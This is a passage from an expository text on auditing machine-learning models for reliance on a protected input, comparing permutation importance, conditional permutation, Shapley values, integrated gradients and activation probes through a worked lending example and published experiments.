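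### Extrapolation

Shuffling can also create cases unlike any in the training data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that takes both sex and pregnancy status as inputs. Shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The result then depends partly on how the model extrapolates to such cases.

To see how much this matters, Hooker and Mentch generated data from a known equation. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. Inputs 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, input 6 had no effect, and the other four had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases, repeated the simulation 50 times, and ranked the inputs by permutation importance.

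When the inputs were independent, all three types of model ranked them correctly. Hooker and Mentch then gave inputs 1 and 2 a correlation of 0.9 without changing the equation. The linear models still ranked the inputs correctly, but the random forests and neural networks now ranked the correlated pair above the other inputs with the same weight, and often above the input with a weight of 1.2.

A smaller simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on input 1, and input 2 had a correlation of 0.9 with input 1. The 200 training cases lay along a diagonal, with both inputs high or both low. Shuffling input 2 produced many cases in the empty corners, with one input high and the other low. A decision tree has no training examples there, so it predicts an average of the outcomes at one end of the diagonal or the other. Which end it uses may depend on input 2, so the forest's prediction changes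 with an input that has no effect on the outcome. A hundred neural networks trained on this kind of data agreed fairly well along the diagonal but much less in the corners, where their predictions fluctuated.

In a variant with up to 5,000 cases, extra data removed the overstatement when the correlation was weak, but the pair still ranked too high when the correlation was strong.

The problem affects some flexible models more than others. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-input test, shuffling inflated the importance of the correlated pair only for the random forest. Their neural network explained about 99% of the variation in new data, compared with 85% for the forest. The network had probably learned something close to the true equation, which would give sensible answers in the corners too.

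Linear models with interactions can also predict very badly on shuffled data. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with an interaction term for every pair of inputs to a dataset of Boston house prices. Shuffling a zoning variable raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices was about 84. When they restricted the shuffle to realistic combinations of inputs, the error rose by 0.72.

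In an audit, extrapolation can be informative as well as a source of error. Hooker and Mentch judge the rankings against the equation that generated the data, and by that standard the forest's ranking is wrong. But the auditor wants to know about the model, and the forest literally relies on input 2, because its output changes with input 2 in the empty corners. She can't tell from the importance score whether anyone will ever submit such a case. If the lender's model received both A and the postcode, shuffling A would raise the share of applications in which the two disagree from 10% to 50%. Such applicants exist, unlike pregnant men, and an audit should probably cover how the model treats them. A swap test also creates such combinations.

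### Shuffling among similar cases

An auditor can limit extrapolation by using conditional permutation, which exchanges values of A only between cases that have the same values of the other inputs. Fisher and colleagues define conditional model reliance as the expected loss after this exchange divided by the ordinary loss. This ratio measures how much the model's accuracy depends on information in A that the other inputs don't supply.

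Suppose the lender's form contains all four entries, the lender uses the direct model, and repayment follows the middle row of the table. The auditor swaps A only between applicants with the same income, channel and postcode area. Since 90% of applicants in a postcode area share the same A, a random swap changes A with a probability of only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The loss rises by 0.04 × 0.18 = 0.0072, and the ratio is 1.04 instead of 1.11.

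If the postcode matched A perfectly, the exchange could never change A, and the ratio would be 1 even though the formula contains A. Conditional permutation can therefore fail to detect real reliance (a false negative), and the risk grows with the strength of the proxy.

Exact matches are also hard to find when applications have many detailed entries. The lender's three other entries make only eight groups, so a sample of 1,000 applicants will usually supply enough matches. With income in dollars and dozens of other entries, most applicants would match nobody. Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting the input from the others and shuffling only the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values. Borgonovo and colleagues show, for two inputs with a correlation of 0.95, that this can still produce values outside the range of the data.

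Borgonovo and colleagues propose three alternatives. The first replaces each input's values with the values of the same rank in a normal distribution, shuffles the residuals on that scale, and converts the results back to the original scale, where they stay within the observed range. If the rescaled inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution, the new cases have the same distribution as the real ones. The second uses the same rescaling but replaces the shuffled values with knockoffs, which are artificial inputs built to reproduce the correlations among the originals.

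Both methods are meant to answer the same question as conditional permutation. In the ten-input test, the correct value for each input in the correlated pair is about 0.033, compared with 0.167 when the inputs are independent. Both methods came close for the linear model and the neural network, but were less consistent for the random forest. They disagreed on the Boston data, where the zoning variable still had an importance of 54 with knockoffs.

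The third proposal cuts the range of an input into short intervals and compares the model's predictions at the two ends of the interval that contains each case, so every comparison stays close to a real case. One index built this way was far from the correct values in the ten-input test. Another, based on the rate of change within each interval, gave the correlated pair the same importance as the other inputs with a weight of 1. Those scores are wrong as a measure of the information unique to an input, but reasonable as a measure of how strongly the output responds to small changes in it.

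All three proposals suit inputs with many possible values. A yes-or-no input such as A has only two ranks and no short intervals, so an auditor of the lender's model would do better to match applicants exactly.

### Retraining without the input

The developer can also delete A, train a new model and compare the two losses. In the middle row of the table, the best model without A is 0.32 + 0.4I + 0.16P. Its expected loss is 0.1936, only 2% more than the direct model's 0.19.

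| Procedure | Ratio of losses | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle A among all applicants | 1.11 | How much does this model's accuracy depend on A? |
| Shuffle A among applicants who match on I, P and S | 1.04 | How much does it depend on what A adds to the other inputs? |
| Retrain without A | 1.02 | How well could the lender predict without A? |

The retrained model uses the postcode in place of A, so it predicts nearly as well. Fisher and colleagues call this measure algorithm reliance because it describes the training procedure rather than either model.

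Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining or conditional permutation instead of ordinary shuffling, because both avoid extrapolation. They prove that, for linear models fitted by least squares, conditional permutation raises the loss by approximately twice as much as deleting the input. The lender's figures fit this, with a rise of 0.0072 from conditional permutation and 0.0036 from deletion. Hooker and Mentch also tested shuffling the input and then retraining, which keeps the number of inputs the same. In hourly bicycle rental data, temperature ranked as important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant when the model was retrained after shuffling, presumably because other inputs carried much of the same information.

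This is a good reason to retrain if the purpose is to understand bicycle rentals, or to learn what the lender would lose if it stopped using A, but it is a poor basis for concluding that a model already in use doesn't rely on A.

The same caution applies to a variant that measures fairness instead of accuracy. In *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026) shuffle or remove an input, retrain the model, and record the change in a measure of bias, such as the gap between two groups' average predictions. Using census data on 45,222 people, they found that being recorded as a husband contributed most to the gender bias of a model predicting income. Weekly working hours also contributed to the bias but made the predictions more accurate. Such scores can help a developer decide which inputs to remove. An auditor could adapt the method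 to a finished model by shuffling the input without retraining.

### The range over all good models

Fisher and colleagues developed model class reliance partly for cases where the auditor cannot query the model. They start with a type of model, such as all linear models, and a reference model of that type. They then find the lowest and highest model reliance among all models of that type whose expected loss is at most a chosen amount above the reference model's. If the highest value is close to 1, no accurate model of this type relies much on the input. If the lowest is well above 1, every accurate model of this type relies on it.

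The range can be wide when inputs overlap. If the lender tolerates a loss up to 2% above the best possible, its acceptable linear models include the direct model, with a reliance on A of 1.11, and the retrained model, with a reliance of 1.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, the secret score of reoffending risk, which does not explicitly use race. Using public records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were listed as African-American or Caucasian, they looked for models that could predict each defendant's COMPAS score for violent reoffending. Because the models predicted the score itself, a rise in loss after shuffling an input would show that the input helped to predict the score, whether or not it helped to predict crime.

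They divided the inputs into two groups and shuffled each group as a unit. The "admissible" inputs were age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony, and the "inadmissible" ones were race and sex. They used 500 defendants to choose a flexible class of models and train the reference model, and the other 2,873 to estimate reliance. The tolerance was about 10% of the reference model's loss.

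| Inputs shuffled | Reference model | Range over good models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Fisher and colleagues conclude from these figures that race and sex play between no role and a modest role in the score, and matter less than the admissible inputs. They also retrained without race and sex, and the loss fell to 0.94 of its former value. That result alone could not have ruled out an accurate model with a reliance of 1.56.

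The conclusion assumes that the class contains at least one accurate model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. Nobody outside the company can inspect COMPAS to check this. If COMPAS used such proxies in a way that no model in the class could reproduce, its true reliance could lie outside the range. A ratio of 1.56 would mean that shuffling race and sex made the prediction errors 56% larger, which is not negligible, and the analysis cannot separate race from sex. The division of inputs is also imperfect. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that prior convictions for minor offences may act as a proxy for race where arrest rates differ between groups.

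The range is hard to compute for most types of model. Fisher and colleagues could do it for linear models and for the flexible class they used on COMPAS, but left neural networks as an open problem. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, solved it for small decision trees. Their program proves that large parts of the space of possible trees contain no good ones, and lists every good tree in the rest. On the COMPAS records, one setting with a 15% tolerance produced about a trillion good trees.

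With a tighter tolerance, Xin and colleagues could calculate how much every good tree relied on each input, and so find the exact range. On the COMPAS records, some good trees relied heavily on inputs based on the number of prior offences. On a survey about coupons for bars, every good tree relied most on how often the person already went to bars. A more obvious way to explore the alternatives, training trees on random subsets of the data, found only a tiny fraction of the good trees. An auditor who tried a few dozen models and saw little reliance on A could therefore easily have missed the ones that use it most.

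## Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Permutation importance describes a model's behaviour over a whole population, but a rejected applicant will probably want to know about her own score. An attribution method takes the difference between her score and a reference score and divides it among her inputs. Under the lender's direct model, the average score is 0.6, and an applicant with low income and A = 0 scores 0.3. With the average as the reference, an attribution method might divide the difference of −0.3 into −0.2 for her income and −0.1 for A.

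### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised his formula in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. In machine learning, the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the gap between one applicant's score and the average score. Imagine revealing the applicant's inputs one at a time and updating the expected score after each. The Shapley value of an input is the change in the expected score when that input is revealed, averaged over every possible order:

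φⱼ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(K_R ∪ {j}) − v(K_R)].

Here n is the number of inputs, R is an order in which the inputs are revealed, K_R is the set of inputs revealed before input j, and v(K) is the expected score when the auditor knows the inputs in K. The attributions add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average score, a property called completeness.

The interventional and conditional versions differ in how the auditor calculates v(K). For an interventional value, she fixes the known inputs and draws the others from the whole population, ignoring any association between the two sets. For a conditional value, she averages only over people who share the applicant's known inputs.

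In the direct model, A has the same effect whatever the other inputs are, so the interventional version gives A an attribution of +0.1 for applicants with A = 1 and −0.1 for the rest. This is half the swap effect of 0.2, because the method compares each applicant with the average applicant. A gets 0 in the proxy model and +0.05 or −0.05 in the combination model, where the method splits the credit between A and the application channel S.

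The conditional version gives a different answer for the proxy model. For an applicant with A = P = 1, the postcode term adds 0.1 to the expected score before the auditor knows either value. If she learns A first, she knows that P is 1 with a probability of 0.9, so the term rises to 0.18, and learning P then raises it to 0.2. If she learns P first, the term rises to 0.2 and learning A adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the change is (0.08 + 0)/2 = 0.04 for A and (0.1 + 0.02)/2 = 0.06 for P. A therefore gets 40% of the credit, even though the model never uses it.

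The table gives both versions for an applicant with A = P = 1 who applied at a branch (S = 0), when the explanation covers all four entries.

| Model | A, interventional | P, interventional | A, conditional | P, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Proxy | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Combination | 0.05 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.013 |

### Which version should an audit use?

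SHAP, the software package that popularized Shapley values, contributed to the confusion between their conditional and interventional versions. In the 2017 paper behind it, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee defined attributions by the conditional version but calculated the interventional one as an approximation, which is exact when inputs are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation.

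Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that these improvements were a mistake and that the supposed approximation was correct. They consider a function that returns its first input and ignores its second, in data where the two are always equal. The conditional version gives both inputs the same credit, even though only the first affects the output. They propose treating the model as a physical system whose inputs cause its output. The interventional calculation then finds an input's effect by setting that input and leaving the others as they naturally occur. Like a swap test, this requires no causal theory of the world outside the computer.

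The opposing argument is that interventional attributions, like shuffling, can depend on extrapolation to unrealistic cases such as pregnant men.

Chen and colleagues tested the two versions on tasks with different purposes. In one, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by attribution and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, because the conditional version attributed influence to inputs the model barely used.

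For the other task, they used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional version recovered more of the 40 genes because it could credit a gene the model had dropped. This is useful to a biologist, who wants to learn about the genes and cares little about the particular model.

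The interventional version suits an audit better because an audit is about a particular model. But Chen and colleagues also see a use for the conditional version in detecting bias. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. When they added body mass index to the explanation, the conditional version gave it credit even though the model never used it. They suggest that the same calculation could reveal a model's dependence on a sensitive characteristic that the developer left out, though they note that an auditor could also look for correlations directly.

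The conditional version does flag the proxy model, but the size of the attribution is hard to interpret. If A were the only entry in the explanation, it would get 0.08, which is half the gap between the two groups' average scores. If the form recorded the postcode twice, A's share would fall from 0.04 to about 0.027, even with the same model and applicants. A would also get credit in a model that used only income, if income were associated with A. An auditor who found such credit would still have to work out which input it came from and whether the lender had a good reason to use that input.

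*Causal Shapley values* offer a third option, in which setting an input also changes whatever that input influences in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that the result can depend on the assumed causes even when the data are the same, as with counterfactual fairness. In the proxy model, A would get 0.04 if it determined where people live, and 0 if A and the postcode only had a common cause.

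The labels "interventional" and "conditional" are also unreliable. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists as support for the interventional version several papers that Chen and colleagues list as support for the conditional one, and vice versa. An auditor who receives Shapley values should therefore ask how the analyst filled in the missing inputs.

In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) call an input important if knowing its value helps to predict the model's output, rather than asking what happens when the input changes. Their method learns an additive formula from outputs the model has already produced, with random subsets of the inputs hidden during training. It needs no new queries, whereas SHAP, according to the paper, uses 500 per explanation by default. The method can also include information that the model never received, such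 as the race of an applicant whose résumé doesn't state it.

The method of Rawal and colleagues can give an input the opposite sign from SHAP. For one 30-year-old in a diabetes dataset, age raised the predicted risk according to SHAP and lowered it according to their method. Both results could be correct, since the two methods measure different things. In an audit, the additive formula can miss an input that the model relies on. In the lender's combination model, neither A nor the application channel predicts the score on its own, so the formula would give A no importance even though every swap changes the score.

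Reporting correlated inputs together may avoid part of the dispute. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions when some inputs are correlated, and recommends attributions to groups of inputs instead. In both the lender's proxy model and the direct model, A and P together get 0.1 for an applicant with A = P = 1 under either version. The joint figure shows that the model uses A or something associated with it, but not which, so it would suit a rule that forbids both.

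### Integrated gradients

An X-ray has many thousands of pixels, far too many to reveal in every order. Integrated gradients use the slopes inside a neural network instead. The auditor chooses a baseline input x′, often an entirely black image, and blends it gradually into the real input x. At each step she records how steeply the output changes with each pixel. The attribution for input j is

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

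where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), so this method is also complete. Janzing and colleagues recount a proof that, among methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the input, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

The choice of baseline can determine whether an auditor sees any reliance. In the direct model, the slope for A is always 0.2. If the baseline has A = 0, the attribution for A is 0.2 for applicants with A = 1 and 0 for applicants with A = 0. If the baseline has A = 1, the attribution is 0 for applicants with A = 1 and −0.2 for applicants with A = 0. An auditor who used a baseline of zeros and examined only rejected applicants with A = 0 would therefore see no reliance on A.

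The same thing happens in images. Because the formula multiplies by xⱼ − x′ⱼ, a black pixel gets no attribution when the baseline is black. If a hospital's scanner left a black border that revealed where the scan came from, the heatmap would not highlight the border. Text has no obvious baseline either. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues tried eight configurations of integrated gradients for text. The configurations differed in the baseline, the number of steps, and whether they explained the probability or the raw score behind it.

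### Models with planted reliance

We can check the lender's attributions against its formulas, but nobody can read a neural network that way. Researchers instead train networks to rely on inputs chosen in advance, then test whether an attribution method identifies those inputs.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested attributions on networks trained with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For the hand X-rays, which were used to estimate children's bone age, they pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. They trained other networks on images with a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned one of these signals, they added the signal to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted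 a network as reliant if this moved more than 85% of the images into the class associated with the signal, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10% for every signal they tested. This check is a swap test, so they judged the attributions against the results of a swap.

They then compared heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag, using a visual similarity score where 1 means identical. The table shows the average scores for integrated gradients.

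| Task | Network relies on the tag | Network does not rely on the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag in networks that relied on it, but for the dog photographs, they highlighted it almost as strongly in networks that did not. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would learn little without a normal network for comparison. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

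Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that this kind of similarity score is hard to interpret. Artificial heatmaps they made from pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure in the table's first column, compared with 1 for ideal heatmaps, so a gap of 0.02 might be less trivial than it looks. The size of the scores in the table is weaker evidence than what people could do with the heatmaps.

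Adebayo and colleagues tested that too. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned half the groups about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. Adebayo and colleagues report these median ratings for the classifiers that relied on such a signal:

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
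|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, an attribution method | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, which scores concepts the user names | 3 | 2 |

The heatmaps lowered people's confidence in the faulty classifier, but only to the midpoint of the scale. Only the group given both a warning and scores for named concepts clearly rejected it. This result supports using attributions to follow up a specific suspicion more than to search for unknown cues.

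Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human judge with a classifier. They planted three signals, a small square, a stripe and faint noise, and for each one trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on heatmaps from 140 of these 200 networks and tested it on the other 60. On one set of simple shapes, it identified from a single heatmap whether a network relied on the signal with 80% accuracy for the square, 83% for the stripe and 72% for the noise, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was higher on images from the affected class without the signal, reaching 90% for the stripe.

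Heatmaps contain evidence that people often cannot see, but the classifier had learned from 70 networks known to have the same fault. An auditor who doesn't know the forbidden cue has no such set of networks to train a classifier on, so the experiment doesn't show that she could find the cue.

In text, a planted signal can be a single word, and the test has a clear hit rate. Bastings and colleagues added artificial words to film reviews and Wikipedia comments so that a word's presence determined the label. In harder versions, the word counted only if another word was also present, or the order of two words determined the label. Networks trained on these texts reached at least 99.7% accuracy on new examples where only the planted words indicated the label, while networks trained on the original texts reached 50%.

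A method scored a hit if it ranked a planted word as the most important for the simplest shortcut, or among the top two for the others. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that earlier researchers had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT, a widely used language network. Small choices in how to calculate the attributions made a significant difference.

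Attribution methods can disagree sharply about a single prediction. Bastings and colleagues give the example of a film review for which one method ranked the word "eastwood" as the most important to BERT's prediction, two ranked it as the least important, and integrated gradients ranked it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model relied on actors' names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

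Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, examined how heatmaps change after an attempt to remove the reliance. They trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs selected so that smiling was associated with wearing a necktie, and measured what share of the heatmap fell in a rectangle around the neck. Several methods of retraining or editing the network reduced both this share and the gap in error rates between people with and without neckties. Changing only the decision cutoff generally reduced the gap too, but left the heatmaps unchanged.

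That is to be expected, since a cutoff changes the decisions without changing the scores. A heatmap and a comparison of groups can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same repair. The experiment didn't involve swapping the necktie itself, so the fall in attribution is only indirect evidence that the network had stopped using it.

### Attributions and changed decisions

An auditor with limited time might review the decisions in which A received the largest share of the attribution. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tested this strategy and found that it did worse than chance.

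Barach used census records as a stand-in for job applications and trained a model to predict high income from inputs that included sex, race and whether the person was over forty. He then set these three protected inputs to the values of the advantaged groups for 14,653 people kept out of training, and the model's decision changed for 8% of them. He ranked the decisions in several ways and calculated the probability that a randomly chosen changed decision would rank above a randomly chosen unchanged one, which would be 0.5 for a random ranking.

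| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| Size of the change in score after the swap | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the cutoff | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Protected inputs' share of the total attribution | 0.265 |

The attribution share failed because it does not depend on the cutoff. The same problem arises with the lender's direct model. Ignoring signs, the attributions are 0.1 for A and 0.2 for income for every applicant, so A's share is always a third. But at a cutoff of 0.8, swapping A changes the decision only for applicants with high incomes.

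A high figure like 0.963 was almost guaranteed, because Barach used the same swap to define a changed decision and to rank the decisions by the size of its effect. The comparison is also unfair to attributions in general. In an additive model, the attributions to the protected inputs add up exactly to the swap effect if the analyst uses the swap's replacement values as the baseline. Dividing by the total attribution discards this information.

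Attributions can also misstate the effect when they come from a simplified copy of the model, as Barach's did. In his example, a rejected woman's score rose about 38 points after the swap, from 28.1 to 66.3, but the attributions for sex, age and race account for only 21.5 of those points.

### When attributions cannot settle the question

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit that applies to every complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that when a model adds up separate terms, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own term.

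Suppose one term in a lender's score depends on age, and equals 0 at age 30 and 0.2 at age 60. With a baseline of 30, completeness and linearity require the attribution for a 60-year-old's age to be 0.2, whether the term is rising, falling or flat at 60. So a positive attribution doesn't mean that a slightly older applicant would score higher, or even that a small change in age would affect the score.

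Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on tests that use these attributions. In such a test, an auditor uses an attribution to decide whether the model's output is sensitive to small changes in the input near one case. Her test has two success rates, one for recognising sensitive models and one for recognising insensitive ones, each measured on the model she is most likely to misjudge. The two rates can add up to at most 1, a total she could also reach by ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin.

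The theorem requires a model type flexible enough to behave one way near the case and almost any way further from it. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify, but linear models don't, and attributions usually give the right answer for them. The input must also vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, and the baseline must include values that aren't near the case. The success rates describe the worst case, so they don't show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues address this separately, and report failures on average in a class of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets.

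The theorem does not cover a yes-or-no input such as A, but the same failure can occur. In the combination model, an applicant with A = 1 who applies on the website does not get the extra 0.2. If the baseline is an applicant with A = 0 and the same income who applies at the branch, that applicant does not get it either, so there is no difference in score to divide, and A's Shapley value is 0. However, changing A alone would raise the website applicant's score by 0.2.

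Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that mistakenly treated Shapley values close to zero as proof that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

Some inferences from an attribution are still safe under the theorem. If the output never changes with A, the interventional Shapley value of A is zero for everyone. A nonzero value, calculated exactly, therefore proves that the model is sensitive to A for some combination of inputs, though perhaps an unrealistic one. But the auditor can't conclude from a single zero that the model ignores A, or tell from the value's sign whether a small change in A would raise or lower the output. For those questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly with altered inputs, which for the lender's A amounts to a swap test.

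Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are closely correlated, the conclusion of a SHAP-based audit for proxy discrimination is "a coin flip across training seeds". A training seed is the number that determines the random choices made during training, so changing it can produce a different model from the same data.

Their theorem concerns rankings of inputs by importance. A ranking is faithful if it reflects the model, stable if it stays the same after retraining, and complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order. (Completeness means something different for Shapley values.) The proof is essentially the following example. Suppose the postcode matched A perfectly in the lender's records. The direct and proxy models would then give the same score to everyone in the data, and training might produce either. A faithful ranking puts A above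 P for the direct model and P above A for the proxy model, but a stable ranking must be the same for both, so no complete ranking can be both faithful and stable.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also explain why some types of model are more prone to this instability. Gradient boosting builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. When two inputs are correlated, the one the first tree uses supplies most of the information they share, leaving less for the other to contribute. In their simplest formula, this exaggerates the importance of the first input by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. At the lender's correlation of 0.8, the factor is about 2.8. Lasso, a method for fitting sparse linear models, may drop one of the inputs altogether.

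The conditional version doesn't prevent the reversal. With the lender's actual correlation, A gets more credit than P in the direct model and less than P in the proxy model, as the earlier table shows.

But this doesn't make the result of auditing one fixed model random. If half the retrained models use A and half use the postcode, auditors who examine different models should reach different conclusions, and each can be right. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model. To find out whether the lender's current model uses A, an auditor doesn't need to rank A against the postcode. She can use sixteen queries to check whether changing A ever changes the score.

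They verified their theorems with Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the definitions, but it can't show that a ranking shared by many retrained models is what an auditor needs.

They propose averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models, which makes the ranking stable and gives equal rank to inputs that are interchangeable in the data. In the lender's case, the average would give A and the postcode about equal importance. An auditor who relied on that average would wrongly report that the proxy model uses A, and would understate the direct model's use of A by about half.

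The average is more appropriate when an auditor is judging the lender's training procedure, or cannot query the deployed model and has to train substitutes. The instability also limits how long an audit of a single model remains valid. A lender that retrains every month could pass in March with a model that ignores A and be using one that relies on A in April, even if its data and code have not changed.

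## Looking for the forbidden information inside the model

An auditor who has a neural network's weights can examine its activations as well as its outputs. She usually trains a probe to predict A from the activations in one layer. If the probe succeeds, she still has to find out whether the rest of the network uses A.

### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose the lender scores applicants with a neural network. The auditor freezes the network's weights and runs past applications through the network. For each applicant, she records the activations in one layer along with the applicant's value of A. She trains the probe on some of these records and tests it on the rest. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff. A more flexible probe is itself a small neural network and can detect patterns that no weighted sum can.

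Accuracy is a poor measure when one group is much larger than the other, because a probe can be highly accurate by always predicting the larger group. So researchers often report the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random member of a group higher than a random non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

A high score may reflect what the probe learned in training more than what the network represents. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo, a language network that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, where every word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict random labels,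 so the probe has to memorise the label for each word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Their higher accuracy on the first layer may simply reflect that the word is easier to identify there.

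*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Its own probe scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This small gap made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. A layer that identifies each word already supplies much of what a probe needs to look up a random label, so low selectivity can reflect the network as well as the probe.

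An audit needs to control for other information that a probe could use to predict the forbidden input. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a language model's activations from one run into another would recover the right answer. Copies from early in the model's reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained new probes. The original probes' AUCs were higher than the new probes' by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another. An auditor of X-ray models could similarly shuffle patients' recorded race within each hospital and train a new probe. If it did as well as the original, the original probe would be detecting the hospital rather than race.

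An audit that uses many detection methods still needs controls. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 software package, applies thirteen methods to the activations of medical imaging networks. Three of them gave a positive result every time on artificial data that contained nothing to detect.

### Information that the model carries but does not use

Suppose the last hidden layer of the lender's network consists of two numbers, income I and postcode area P, and the score is 0.3 + 0.4I + 0 × P. A probe on this layer predicts A with 90% accuracy, because the postcode matches A in 90% of cases. But the postcode's weight is 0, so the score depends only on income. Raising that weight to 0.2 would turn the network into the proxy model, but the probe's accuracy would still be 90%, because the layer would be the same.

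Real networks also carry information that doesn't help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on pairs of sentences whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate when the network had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% accurate when it had been trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. The results were similar when the probe had to tell whether the subject or object of a sentence was singular or plural.

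Much of this information came from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Other researchers had trained these embeddings on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training data.

In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks. Today's networks are far larger than any in the study, so they can probably store more irrelevant information.

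### What a failed probe can rule out

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result from a probe can be more informative than a positive one. Still, failing to decode A from a layer doesn't prove that the model ignores A. A linear probe can miss information that a flexible one would find, and either can fail for lack of training examples. Some networks also have connections that bypass a layer, so A could reach the output by another route. In a language model, each word has its own activations, so a probe on the last word's activations in an early layer could miss information about the applicant's name that later layers will retrieve from the name's activations.

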